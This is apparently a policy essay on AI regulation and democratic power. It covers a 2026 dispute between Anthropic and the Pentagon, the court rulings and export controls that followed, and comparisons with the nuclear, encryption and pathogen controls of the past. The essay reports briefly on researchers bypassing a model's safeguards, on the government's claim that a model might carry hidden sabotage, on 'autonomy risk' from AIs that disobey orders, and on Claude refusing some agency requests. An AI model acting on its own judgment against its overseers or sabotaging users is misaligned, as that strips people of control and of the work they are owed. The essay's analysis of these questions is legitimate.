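The process can start with honest legislators who fear a danger that nobody can yet describe exactly. They write a broad phrase into the law, such as "catastrophic risk", because a narrow one might miss the next threat. Officials then have discretion to decide which models the phrase covers. Any company that needs their approval for its next product has a reason to please them, even if the officials have never threatened anyone. A leader may eventually want something unrelated to safety from the company, such as silence about a scandal or help against opponents, and will already have the means to get it.

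The power can silence critics even if nobody uses it. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, and its managers think that criticising the government would add two percentage points to the chance of a ban that would halve its revenue. Speaking out would then cost an expected $200 million a year, so they keep quiet. No official has done anything that a court could review. Political philosophers call this domination: being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it.

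Patel gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2026, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He imagined a would-be despot whose officials call a model deceptive or manipulative if it criticises tariffs, and forbid its release. If a model won't help with mass surveillance, they call it a threat to national security. If it refuses any government order because of its own sense of right and wrong, they call that "autonomy risk", the danger of AI acting independently of human commands. Patel compared passing a law that grants such powers to handing "a fully loaded bazooka to a future power hungry leader".

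The abuse in the tariff example is the easiest to guard against. An American court would probably recognise a ban on an opinion about tariffs as censorship, and legislators can define their terms more tightly than Patel assumes. California's 2025 law, for instance, ties catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Officials would still have to judge how likely a model was to contribute to such an incident, but they couldn't plausibly apply the definition to a chatbot's views on trade.

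Better drafting does less to solve the problem of refusals. Many safety rules are meant to stop AI systems from disobeying the people in charge, but a system that refuses to help crush a protest is also disobeying them. Patel points out that East German border guards declined to fire on their fellow citizens in 1989, and that a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol by not reporting what he rightly judged to be a false warning of an American missile attack. As machines took over the guards' jobs, a law that required perfectly obedient AI would remove the protection that such refusals provide. But a law that let AI disobey whenever it thought best would also be dangerous, and Patel doesn't claim to know who should decide when AI may disobey.

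He also gives a real example of officials stretching a legal term. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the National Security Agency used it to justify collecting every phone record in America, arguing that some of the records might be relevant to a future investigation. The programme ran for years under a secret court order, until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. "Relevant" is not an especially vague word, so secrecy probably mattered as much as the drafting, because few people could object to an interpretation they had never seen.

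### Anthropic's two limits

A contract dispute prompted Patel's essay. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in place, and had recorded no concern about the company as a supplier before March 2026.

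In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human oversight, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explained the second point on EconTalk (2026). Agencies can legally buy Americans' phone location data, and in much of national security law, analysing purchased data doesn't count as surveillance. So once AI removes the shortage of analysts, an agency can keep a promise to obey the law and still do much that most people would call mass surveillance.

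On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

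The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post that called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He said companies doing business with the military could not conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here."

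Michael also wrote the risk assessment, a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. He complained about Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. It dropped that claim because Anthropic cannot reach the model once it is running on the department's systems, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage.

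More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its own business elsewhere, and the disputed contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. If "multiple" means at least two, the punishment was at least twenty times that amount.

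### Two courts and two definitions

The department had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company went to two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors having unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

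The statute in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not an open argument over contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that nothing less intrusive would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth had stated that no alternative was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had looked for one. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold.

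The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a 2018 supply chain law. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

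Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

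The majority's concern was reasonable, because a commander has to know whether a tool will work. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, though Anthropic fixed that problem quickly. But the majority read the law very broadly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the words "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company arranges and controls the design of its product. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the law now presumptively reaches every government contractor. In practice a contractor that accepts all the department's terms has little to fear, but it then depends on official goodwill in the way Patel describes.

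The results differed partly because of wording and partly because judges disagree about how much to defer to the military. Lin found an enforceable limit in the word "subvert", while the majority in Washington found hardly any limit in "manipulate". Lin also had unusually good evidence of motive, because Trump and Hegseth had published theirs on social media. A more discreet official could have issued the same designation and left a judge with much less evidence. Lin observed that the department could enforce even the unlawful ban by quietly declining to hire contractors who ignored it.

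Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once. While the request is pending, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, though other agencies may use it.

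### Licensing without a licensing law

During these cases, the government started to control the release of AI models more generally. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a "voluntary framework" by 1 August. According to *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis (Conner, 2026), companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Heath (2026) objected on 8 June, in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, answers public comments and gives reasons that a court can review.

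Four days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, its new public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that export controls normally restrict specific uses, such as building a weapon, but this order covered a whole service and a whole class of users.

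The government had a safety reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. An anonymous White House official said the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The security executive Katie Moussouris said the information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government never publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

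The Commerce Department lifted the controls after nineteen days, and both models returned on 1 July, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. These are sensible commitments, but the two sides negotiated the terms in private, so other companies can't tell what the government will expect of them, and Anthropic's future products now depend partly on its relations with the officials who withdrew the last ones.

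The US government has treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike, which suggests a general policy of deciding which models may be released and to whom, although Congress has passed no law that requires a licence. On 29 June Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. According to Conner, OpenAI limited the model's first release at the government's request. It was natural to suspect that the government was again punishing Anthropic for defying the Pentagon, but this is less likely because retaliation can't explain the limits on Anthropic's main rival.

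In October Conner called the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, so the public did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Voters can't judge an unpublished rule, and a company can't easily challenge one in court. The company may also not want to challenge the rule if it needs approval for its next model.

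None of this proves that officials have used the framework against a critic, and they may have applied it carefully. Secrecy about how they test for dangerous abilities may also be justified, since attackers could learn from the details. But that does not justify hiding which companies the framework covers or what those companies have to do.

### Whether a company may set terms for an elected government

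Hegseth made a democratic argument of his own, writing that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made the case more carefully. He argued that even a term as innocent as a ban on targeting civilians raises questions about who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a supplier helps to answer those questions, in his view, corporate executives rather than elected leaders are regulating the military.

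People who distrust this administration can accept much of that. Patel says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, during any war Musk considers unjust. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees that invoking national security can't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a vendor supplying a vital military system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

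Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replied that this could be a good reason to end the contract, but not to try to destroy the company. In his view, Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders should direct the military and that citizens must do whatever those leaders ask. The second meaning is closer to how China and North Korea work. People in a democracy can refuse to work on projects they think are wrong without the government ruining them for it.

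Wiblin's distinction answers the charge as Hegseth made it. Elected leaders rule through laws, and the government later conceded that no law authorised the ban that was the most sweeping part of Hegseth's announcement. It's hard to defend that ban on democratic grounds when elected representatives never voted for it.

His other arguments are weaker. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military uses as to oppose it. But executives aren't accountable to the people polled, and their next restriction might be unpopular. He also suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. That is a good reason for Congress to impose limits, since a company can drop its own whenever it likes.

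Luckey's worry also becomes more serious when the government has fewer alternatives. Ball said that Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems when the department reopened the contract, so for a time Anthropic's terms limited what the military could do with such models. That power was temporary, because Anthropic offered to help the department switch suppliers and OpenAI soon agreed to provide its models. If one company ever had a lasting lead, its terms of service would in effect be public policy. One reader of Wiblin's argument warned that people were already becoming uncritical supporters of Anthropic because its opponent had behaved so badly.

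### Too much power or too little law

Critics also called supporters of regulation hypocrites. The investor Marc Andreessen said that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answered that someone can want a fire chief to be able to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. His position is consistent, but it could still be imprudent. Anyone who wants to create such a power also has to consider who will hold it.

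The year's events can be read as showing that such powers invite abuse. Congress wrote the supply chain laws to protect government computers from sabotage by hostile actors, and the government used them on an American company that wouldn't change a contract. Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the threat alone was probably reason enough to repeal the law, however useful it was against Chinese companies such as Huawei. Patel asks why officials who can do this with statutes unrelated to AI should be given one designed to control it. He thinks Anthropic has been naive to campaign for regulation. He would rather ban specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws that limit how the government may use AI.

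On the other reading, the problem was a lack of clear law. Blacklisting Anthropic and withdrawing Fable 5 did not require an AI safety statute, and the government could also have pressured the company through antitrust cases, power plant permits or its own contracts with Anthropic's chip suppliers. Refusing to pass a safety law would leave all those powers in place. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that people who dislike the military's plans for AI should demand legal restrictions on the military, and that those who dislike its treatment of suppliers should strengthen procurement law. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to create a public process for restricting a model, because a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would build free speech protections into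 any licensing system from the start. Anthropic also kept its position after the dispute, and in June Amodei published a legislative proposal for testing frontier models.

The second reading explains more of what happened. Anthropic did best in California, where the statute had a narrow definition and required written reasons, and worse in Washington, where the court read the law broadly and treated the procedural failures as harmless. With Fable 5, it had to negotiate under unpublished criteria. This fits the view that clear rules restrain officials better than no rules do. But the sample is small, and Patel could fairly reply that a frightened Congress is more likely to write a phrase like "otherwise manipulate" than a careful definition.

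A new law could also make matters worse if it left the old powers in place, because it would give a government that wants to punish a company another legal route. If each route had an independent 50 percent chance of surviving in court, the chance that at least one survived would be 75 percent with two routes and about 88 percent with three. These numbers are invented, and judges who reject one route may be more suspicious of the next, but the government did win on one of its two designations of Anthropic. A safety statute would protect companies better if it were the only lawful way to restrict a model on safety grounds, so that officials who couldn't meet its conditions couldn't use export controls instead.

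Courts would still have to enforce those conditions in time to matter. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within a month, which is fast for a court, but her final ruling took six months and the case in Washington is still open. The Commerce Department, by contrast, withdrew two models in an evening. A company that expects to lose most of a product's useful life waiting for a ruling may accept the government's terms even if it would eventually win.

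## What earlier dangerous technologies did to democracies

Democracies have controlled dangerous technologies before, and critics often warned that the controls would destroy freedom. These cases help test premise 3, which says that strict control needs powers a liberal democracy can't keep in check.

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the American historian Lewis Mumford argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age. In the democratic kind, farmers and craftsmen direct their own small-scale work. The authoritarian kind began about 6,000 years ago, when kings organised thousands of labourers into what were effectively human machines. Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of his own age. He thought free people accepted these inventors' systems because of a "magnificent bribe"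 of abundant food, transport and entertainment for anyone who wanted only what the system offered. He meant this as a warning, not a prediction. His argument is hard to test because he counted nearly all large-scale industry as authoritarian, and many countries industrialised and became democratic over the same period.

The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes technologies that require a certain kind of authority to work from those that only favour one. Plato thought a ship at sea required one captain and an obedient crew, while supporters of solar power thought that panels suited local democracy without guaranteeing it. Winner considered the atom bomb the clearest case of a requirement, because something so lethal needs a rigid chain of command under any government. He also distinguished how people run a technology from how they run the society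 around it. Democracies with the bomb therefore have to stop its chain of command from spreading into public life.

Premise 3 is true only if controlling AI requires unchecked power over society at large. A missile crew that obeys orders without debate does not threaten elections. Winner doubted that control of a technology could easily be kept separate from power over society, because people who depend on a technology tend to dismiss moral objections as impractical. He also noticed that people accept drastic changes for the sake of a technology when they would resist the same changes if a politician proposed them.

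### Nuclear secrecy and the power to launch

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the US government the owner of all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It banned private plants that could make enough for a bomb, and it created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with the power to license and inspect other nuclear work. Nobody could see secret data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". As a check, the Act required the Senate to confirm the five commissioners and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Before licensing any new civilian use, the commission had to report on its likely social and political effects and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. The commission also had to refuse or restrict licences that would encourage a monopoly, a danger that also arises in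 licensing AI companies.

The controls on information were the most unusual part. Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that nearly all data about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power were "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone thought of them, even someone who had never worked for the government. An early draft of the law would have left basic science unrestricted, but the drafters found basic science too hard to separate from technical information.

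Secrecy may have been very valuable in at least one case. In 1940, before the government required secrecy, American physicists withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement of graphite wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

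Officials also used the secrecy for worse purposes. In 1947 the commission's staff ordered that documents about radiation experiments on people stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In 1954 the commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and who later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

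A court tested the secrecy law in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public (*Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, *Press*, 1979). In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March, then issued a longer order. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, he reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

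This reasoning is dangerous unless the judge also asks how likely each mistake is, because almost any restriction looks justified when the alternative is annihilation. A reader of Morland's article would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October (Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on the legal question, and Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, notes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent. In 1969, Congress abolished the death penalty for leaking nuclear secrets, but current law still allows life imprisonment (govinfo).

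The power to launch nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with liberal democracy. An American president can order their use without the agreement of Congress, a court or the defence secretary. The usual justification is speed, since a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, leaving the president only minutes to respond. But the president also has sole authority to strike first, when there might be days to consult others. Congress could require a second person's consent for a first strike, but members' proposals for limits of this kind have failed. In Winner's terms, the bomb requires a chain of command but only favours putting one person at the top of it. Voters can remove a president who misuses this power, but probably too late to prevent the harm.

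Dahl regarded this arrangement as a surrender to guardians. The historian Garry Wills went further, arguing in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb created the modern, overly powerful presidency. He is probably partly right, though the Cold War would have strengthened presidents anyway. On V-Dem's measure, the United States remained a liberal democracy for over 50 years with these nuclear powers in place. Strict control of a catastrophic technology can therefore coexist with liberal democracy, at least when the technology depends on rare materials.

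### The plutonium police state

In the 1970s, critics expected civilian nuclear power to threaten freedom more than the bomb had. Reactors produce plutonium, and the industry wanted to separate it from the waste and reuse it as fuel. Trucks and factories across the country would then handle plutonium, 20 pounds of which could make a bomb.

In *Policing Plutonium* (1975), Russell Ayres argued that the government would want to vet plutonium workers and infiltrate any group that might try to steal the material, because accounting checks could miss a theft. Regulators allowed an accounting error of 0.5 percent, which at a plant handling ten tonnes a year would be 50 kilograms, enough for five bombs. Ayres expected little resistance from judges, who had refused only five of 1,676 wiretap applications in 1971 and 1972. One plutonium plant in Oklahoma was already giving its workers lie-detector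 tests, with questions about union membership, talking to reporters and affairs with colleagues.

Ayres thought a successful theft would be far worse for civil liberties. Detectors couldn't find well-wrapped plutonium from a distance, so police would have to search whole neighbourhoods by hand, perhaps under martial law. No court would stop them once a bomb was missing. He concluded that the country had to consider the harm to liberty before it allowed plutonium recycling, and he wanted regulators to publish a study of that harm, much as they did for environmental damage.

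The Austrian writer Robert Jungk popularised the term "nuclear state" at a protest in Brokdorf, West Germany, in 1977. He predicted in a book that fear of terrorists and atomic accidents would lead governments to combine all their records on citizens into one system of control. Days after the protest, the press revealed that the secret service had illegally bugged Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager it wrongly suspected of helping terrorists (Robert Jungk Bibliothek, *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*). The interior minister resigned the next year, partly because of the affair. Jungk was right that fear of nuclear terrorism would tempt officials to break the law, but a free press and a parliament could still punish them for it.

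The expected size of the problem soon shrank. *The Non-State Adversary*, a 1977 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cited early projections of more than a million American plutonium workers by 2020. The newer projection was that at most 20,000 fuel workers would need security clearance in 2000, fewer than one for every 10,000 Americans alive in 1977. Putting the separation and fuel plants on the same site would also avoid shipping pure plutonium. The study described three common views: reject plutonium, accept it with strong safeguards, or accept it with deliberately weaker safeguards and a small permanent risk of theft. Supporters of the third view thought aiming for zero risk would guarantee unbearable intrusions. The AI planners made the same choice when they tolerated some hidden chips so that inspectors could stay out of private homes.

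The police state that Jungk predicted did not arrive. Even the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, which preserves his work, acknowledges this in *Resistance against nuclear armament, inhumane technology*, though it warns that a crisis could still prove him right. This doesn't refute Ayres, because his forecast depended on plutonium recycling. President Carter halted commercial recycling in 1977, mainly to discourage other countries from making bombs, and it later proved too expensive to revive. France is a better test because it has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since the 1980s. It moves the plutonium by road under armed guard and keeps the details secret, yet French voters have continued to change their governments.

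France has used plutonium without becoming a police state, but nobody there has stolen enough for a bomb, so Ayres's prediction about what would follow a theft remains untested. The response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing makes it quite plausible. After two brothers killed three people with homemade bombs, officials asked about a million people to stay indoors while police searched one suburb house by house. The search ended within a day, when police found the surviving suspect. A search for a missing nuclear weapon would cover more homes and might have no obvious end.

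### The retreat from controlling encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users needed it too. Spies and police feared it would stop them from listening to enemies and criminals.

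Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the export rules affected them anyway. Officials readily approved exports only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits, and many companies sold the same weak product in the United States and abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

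The government also proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key, which police could obtain with legal authority. Customers didn't want it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Customers could also reject AI chips with built-in controls, or users could find ways around the controls.

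Software was almost impossible to contain. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Export rules didn't cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

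As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials said he needed a licence, and at first this requirement seemed to cover even his paper explaining the idea. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that computer source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in 1999. It objected especially to officials' power to refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or review by a court.

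The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. From January 2000, companies could export strong encryption to most customers after a single review, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government. Bernstein's case put pressure on officials, but so did the industry's lost sales, and foreign competitors had made the old rule largely pointless. Strict controls on AI might be harder to end, because the leading companies could profit from them.

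After the retreat, the government still wanted to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was secretly spending about $250 million a year on weakening or bypassing encryption. The old rules also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weak keys that programmers had added in the 1990s to comply with export rules.

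### Vetting the people who handle pathogens

Laboratories need dangerous germs to develop vaccines and treatments, but a single stolen sample can be grown into many more. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded by regulating transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to cover possession.

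Laboratories must now register, keep inventories and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone with access, and the law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless those citizens are permanent US residents. The rules apply to a few hundred laboratories and on the order of ten thousand people. Officials must review the list of regulated agents at least every two years and have removed some.

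Vetting has limits. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades, sent the anthrax letters, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove it. A panel of psychiatrists later decided that his history should have disqualified him. Before it focused on Ivins, the government had publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a "person of interest". Hatfill lost his job, sued, and received a settlement worth $5.8 million.

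In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported 30 vials missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to his university. Prosecutors added charges about his research contracts. The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most of the plague-related charges, but convicted him of fraud and of sending samples to Tanzania without the right licence. He went to prison for two years. The charges may have been legally sound, but other scientists could reasonably conclude that reporting a loss was dangerous.

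The rules also made research less efficient. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications with funding and found that select agent research cost two to five times as much per paper after the new laws. More scientists did enter the field, attracted by a large increase in government funding.

Congress mostly regulated samples of dangerous pathogens and left scientific findings alone. In 2011 a government advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board had no power to compel them, and it changed its mind after seeing revised papers. Both journals published the work in 2012. This approach was much less restrictive than classifying research from the moment it is created, but it relied on samples being hard to obtain. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from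 DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. As building viruses this way gets cheaper, more people will be able to make one from its published genetic sequence, and controlling only samples will protect people less.

### Where AI resembles each of them

These controls differed in how many people they affected and how long they lasted. The table compares them with two parts of the AI problem.

| Technology | Does it need scarce materials? | Who must be watched? | Is it also speech? | Did the controls end? |
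|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Nuclear workers | Designs are, plutonium is not | No, though companies may now own nuclear fuel |
| Encryption | No | Potentially every programmer | Source code is | Mostly, in 2000 |
| Pathogens | Yes, but less than before | About ten thousand people with access | Findings are, samples are not | No, but officials revise the list |
| Training frontier AI | Yes, for now | AI companies and data centres | Research is, running chips probably is not | Most proposals are not yet law |
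| Open-weight AI models | Only the hardware to run them | Potentially every user | Courts have not settled this | Nobody can recall the copies |

AI chips are scarce, like uranium, but large numbers of them are easier to police because they use so much electricity. Enough plutonium for a bomb fits in a suitcase, while 10,000 H100 chips, the number that companies would have to declare under Plan A, draw about 7 megawatts, as much as 6,000 American homes. Inspectors looking for a large secret data centre could start with electricity records instead of searching people's homes.

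But a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1945, because physics determines the amount, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI system keeps falling. A rule that resembles nuclear licensing at first could therefore end up affecting as many people as the encryption rules did.

A finished model is more like PGP, since anyone who has the file can copy it, and this changes the problem that worried Ayres. Police who recover stolen plutonium have removed the danger, so there is a strong case for searching a city. If thieves have copied a model, finding one copy achieves little, and a government would have to watch every computer capable of running it or rely on other defences. It is therefore best to protect a dangerous model before anyone steals it, which means vetting and monitoring the company's staff. The select agent rules are a good precedent because they affect a small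 group who chose the work. But the Ivins and Butler cases show that such rules can miss a dangerous insider and frighten honest ones.

The encryption cases protect AI research better than they protect models. A paper about training methods is plainly speech, and so is the source code a researcher writes to express a method. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, and the appeals court in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether machine-readable code deserved the same protection. Courts can also restrict speech that does more than express an idea. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, partly because anyone could use it without understanding how it worked. Courts might therefore allow a narrow ban on releasing a model that helps people make plagues. A ban on publishing better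 algorithms would be closer to the order against *The Progressive*, and judges would have to decide how much evidence of danger the government must show.

Strong encryption protected far more people than it endangered, so abandoning the export rules on it made most people safer. Lifting controls on an open-weight model with dangerous biological knowledge may not have the same effect. The failure to contain PGP shows that governments may be unable to control such a model once it is public, but it doesn't show that releasing the model would be harmless.

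AI controls would probably be hardest to end if they worked. Officials were able to stop restricting encryption because strong encryption turned out to be tolerable. They still guard plutonium because it stays dangerous for thousands of years, but so few people are involved that most citizens never notice. If dangerous AI remains expensive to train, permanent controls on that scale could be bearable. If it becomes cheap and defences don't improve, officials will have the same reason to keep the controls, but they will be watching far more people.

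## Whether authoritarian governments control dangerous technology better

If officials had to watch large numbers of people for decades, voters might tire of it and elect someone who promised to stop. Some writers conclude that only a government that doesn't answer to voters could keep such controls in place. They assume that authoritarian governments can control dangerous technology effectively.

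### Fast decisions and suppressed warnings

An authoritarian government can act without waiting for a parliament or a court. On 30 August 2021 Chinese regulators limited people under 18 to about three hours of online games in a normal week, and the rule took effect two days later. Rulers who expect to stay for decades also have less reason to postpone costs until after the next election. Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis* reports that the political scientist Thea Riofrancos sees long-term state planning as a key part of China's move to clean energy, and such planning may be hard to combine with electoral cycles. An industry also can't threaten an authoritarian government by funding its opponents. Gilman adds in *China's Environmental Authoritarianism* that China's model appeals to foreign leaders who want to keep central control. This appeal is weak evidence that the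 model protects the environment, since those leaders may simply like the control.

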